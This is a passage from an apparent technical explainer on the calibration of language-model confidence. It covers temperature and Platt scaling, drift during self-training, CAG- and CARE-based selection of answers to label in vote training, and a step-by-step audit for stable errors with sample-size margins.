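If the level is the only problem, a developer can correct it after training. A temperature $T$ divides the log-odds of every stated confidence by the same number:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Suppose the model with 85 firm answers can't tell which of them are right, so it states 97% confidence in each, and 40% in each of its 15 scattered answers. A temperature of about 4 turns 97% into 71% and 40% into 47%, which lowers ECE from 0.225 to 0.01. But no temperature can separate answers that start with the same confidence. The 25 stable errors still get the same confidence as the 60 firm answers that are right, so AUROC stays at 0.59.

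Using a separate temperature for each kind of question can partly change how answers rank by confidence. If confident answers are wrong more often in chemistry than in history, chemistry gets a higher temperature and its answers move down the ranking, but their order relative to each other stays the same.

Recalibration takes few labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a temperature to each of several groups of decisions. With 10 graded items per group, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089, and using 320 lowered it only to 0.078. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers instead of one, overtook the temperature at 40 items per group and reached 0.046 with 320.

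A temperature also goes out of date if the model keeps training. In Sumit and colleagues' basic experiment, which used only the model's own answers, accuracy and AUROC hardly changed over five rounds, while confidence rose to about 5 points above the calibrated level. They traced the rise to training twice on each answer and never sampling the least likely words. Repeated self-training doesn't have to make a model more certain. A model that trains once on unrestricted samples of its own text has an expected gradient of zero, and in a single run under those conditions, the entropy of its answers stayed flat, whereas it fell by 60% in the basic experiment.

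They also updated the temperature without new labels. In each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on unlabeled questions matched that of the calibrated original. For all but one training variant, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature refitted on labels. The original calibration still required graded answers, and the method works only while accuracy holds steady. If accuracy collapsed, as it did in many vote-training runs, matching the old entropy would restore the old confidence, which would now be far too high.

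### Which answers are worth checking

Spending a limited labeling budget on the questions where the model is least certain would miss every stable error, because stable errors occur on the questions where the model looks most certain.

An image classification study shows that the choice matters. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) built three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset that encourage confirmation bias. In the first, half of the ten digits appear rarely; in the second, most digits are ambiguous; and in the third, many images are near-duplicates. The table shows accuracy with 250 labeled images.

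| Training and choice of labels | Rare digits | Ambiguous digits | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, random | 69.0% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| FixMatch, most uncertain images | 90.1% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| FixMatch, images least like those already labeled | 90.3% | 78.2% | 92.9% |
| No pseudo-labels, random | 68.9% | 82.3% | 67.8% |

In all three cases, FixMatch worked best when the images to label were chosen to cover the variety of the data. Choosing uncertain images hurt on ambiguous digits because it used up labels on images that have no clear answer. It also did badly early on, with 38.3% accuracy at 50 labels on rare digits, against 51.2% for random choice. On ambiguous digits, no way of choosing labels made FixMatch do as well as training without the unlabeled images.

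Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied the same problem in vote training. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its question and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a list of *advantages*. Their score, the Corrective Advantage Gap (CAG), is the distance between the advantages from the answer key and those from the vote:

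$$\mathrm{CAG} = \lVert A_{\text{key}}-A_{\text{vote}}\rVert_2 .$$

The table applies it to a model that answers the question about Australia's capital eight times. The last column shows how far the agreement label is from the graded label.

| Eight sampled answers | CAG | Error in the confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney | 0 | 0 |
| 5 Sydney, 2 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 5.3 | 0.38 |
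| 7 Sydney, 1 Canberra | 5.7 | 0.75 |
| 7 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 2.8 | 0.88 |
| 8 Sydney | 0 | 1 |

CAG is highest when the model sometimes gives the right answer, because rewards based on the answer key can then favor that answer. A question scores zero if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, since neither the vote nor the key can separate identical answers. For confidence training, however, such questions are the most valuable to check. A developer who wants better confidence labels therefore shouldn't choose questions using a score designed to improve answers.

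The score works fairly well for answers. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and obtained true answers for 20% of them. The figures are average accuracy on six other benchmarks.

| Source of the rewards | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
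| 20% with the highest CAG, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True answers to randomly chosen problems made almost no difference. Choosing the problems by CAG helped the two larger models but not the smallest. That result is an ideal case, because computing CAG requires answers the developer doesn't have yet. CARE, the practical method, predicts CAG instead. One small classifier picks the 10% to 25% of problems whose votes look most reliable, and CARE keeps those votes. A second classifier estimates CAG for the other problems, and CARE obtains true answers where the estimate is highest. It drops the remaining problems, which make up more than half of the total.

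Dropping wrong votes matters because they caused training on votes alone to collapse again. The votes became less accurate before the model's accuracy dropped, and training stayed stable when Wang and colleagues used the answer key to skip every problem with a wrong vote. Wilson and colleagues found wrong votes mostly harmless over 20 steps, but these runs lasted about 540. Buying answers with the highest CAG largely prevented the collapse, while random purchases didn't, even when every purchase corrected a wrong vote.

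### An audit for entrenchment

A developer can test for entrenchment with the following procedure.

1. Set aside questions with answer keys, and don't use them for training, filtering or choosing which version of the model to keep.
2. Before training, sample each question 20 times and record the most common answer, the agreement and the stated confidence.
3. List the wrong answers with at least 90% agreement, along with the right answers that are equally firm. Keep both lists fixed.
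4. After each round, ask for the model's confidence in those same answers and compare it with the earlier figures.
5. Sample and grade all the questions again, to see which errors the model has corrected and which new ones have become stable.
6. Repeat the training with the confidence labels shuffled among the questions.
7. Run the same tests on subjects that the training didn't cover.

Step 4 is the test for entrenchment, and the list of right answers provides a comparison. If confidence falls by ten points on both lists, the model has become more cautious without learning which answers are wrong. Some errors will reach 90% agreement by luck, so the developer should draw a second set of samples before training and use it to measure baseline agreement. Otherwise, agreement will seem to fall after training even if training changed nothing.

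Step 5 guards against labels that describe an earlier model. It also shows whether the gap between the average vote reward and the average reward under the answer key is growing, which He and colleagues recommend as a warning sign for vote training. The shuffled labels in step 6 show how much of the improvement comes from the labels' content. In Cacioli's study, shuffling reduced AUROC to chance.

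The number of checked answers limits what the audit can detect. If a group of $n$ independent answers has accuracy $a$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

| Checked answers in the group | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | ±1.5 points |

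These numbers apply to each group separately. In the FinQA tests, unanimous errors made up 5% to 19% of all answers, so finding 100 of them would take about 500 to 2,000 graded questions. At a rate of 1%, it would take 10,000. To estimate only how often high-agreement answers are wrong, a developer can first measure agreement by sampling the model, which doesn't require an answer key, and then grade a random 400 of them.

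An audit needs fewer questions to detect a change in confidence than a change in accuracy, because it compares confidence in the same answers before and after training. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 wrong answers that the model repeats after training are enough to estimate the average change to within 3 points. Comparing accuracy between two separate groups of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points.

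Sumit and colleagues' experiment shows why checking the most confident answers is useful but difficult. Overall AUROC hardly moved, but accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. That group has only 120 questions, so a drop of this size isn't convincing by itself. The stronger evidence is that average precision, which gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell clearly in all three runs.

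Repeated runs on the same questions add less evidence than the same number of runs on different questions. Ding's estimate that 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong has a 95% interval from 40% to 56%. It is based on about 350 graded entries, which would give a margin of 5 points if they were independent. Because many entries covered the same questions, the interval is about as wide as 150 independent entries would give.

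Mistakes in the answer key also collect among the stable errors, the group that matters most. Suppose a model makes 50 stable errors on 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong on another 20 where the model firmly gives the right answer. The audit would list 70 stable errors, of which 20 (29%) would be false alarms. Every listed answer therefore deserves a manual check like the one Meyer and colleagues made.

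### Questions without an answer key

Many questions people ask have no answer key, and an audit on trivia may be a poor guide to a model's calibration on them. The model trained with Rewarding Doubt had an ECE of 0.02 on trivia and 0.29 on common-sense questions.

One check that doesn't require an answer key is the test behind DINCO, which looks at whether a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers adds up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that totals for RLCR were close to 100% on HotpotQA but too high on unfamiliar datasets. Like DINCO, this test can miss a firmly held misconception.

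Another check is to show the model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as the user's, and compare its confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were generally more confident in an answer when it appeared to be theirs. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. The answer is equally wrong in both cases, so this gap reveals a bias that agreement labels would miss.

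*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) adjusts a model's confidence without labels by using a second model that is better calibrated, such as the version from before instruction tuning. The developer has to know which model is better calibrated, and checking this could take about 750 graded answers if it isn't known in advance.

For questions that specialists can judge, the most direct evidence is a small random sample of answers that they grade. If a model states 95% confidence on legal questions, a lawyer who checks 100 of those answers can tell whether about 95 are right or only 70. The lawyer should grade them without seeing the model's confidence, because a persuasive wrong answer stated with 95% confidence could mislead the lawyer too.
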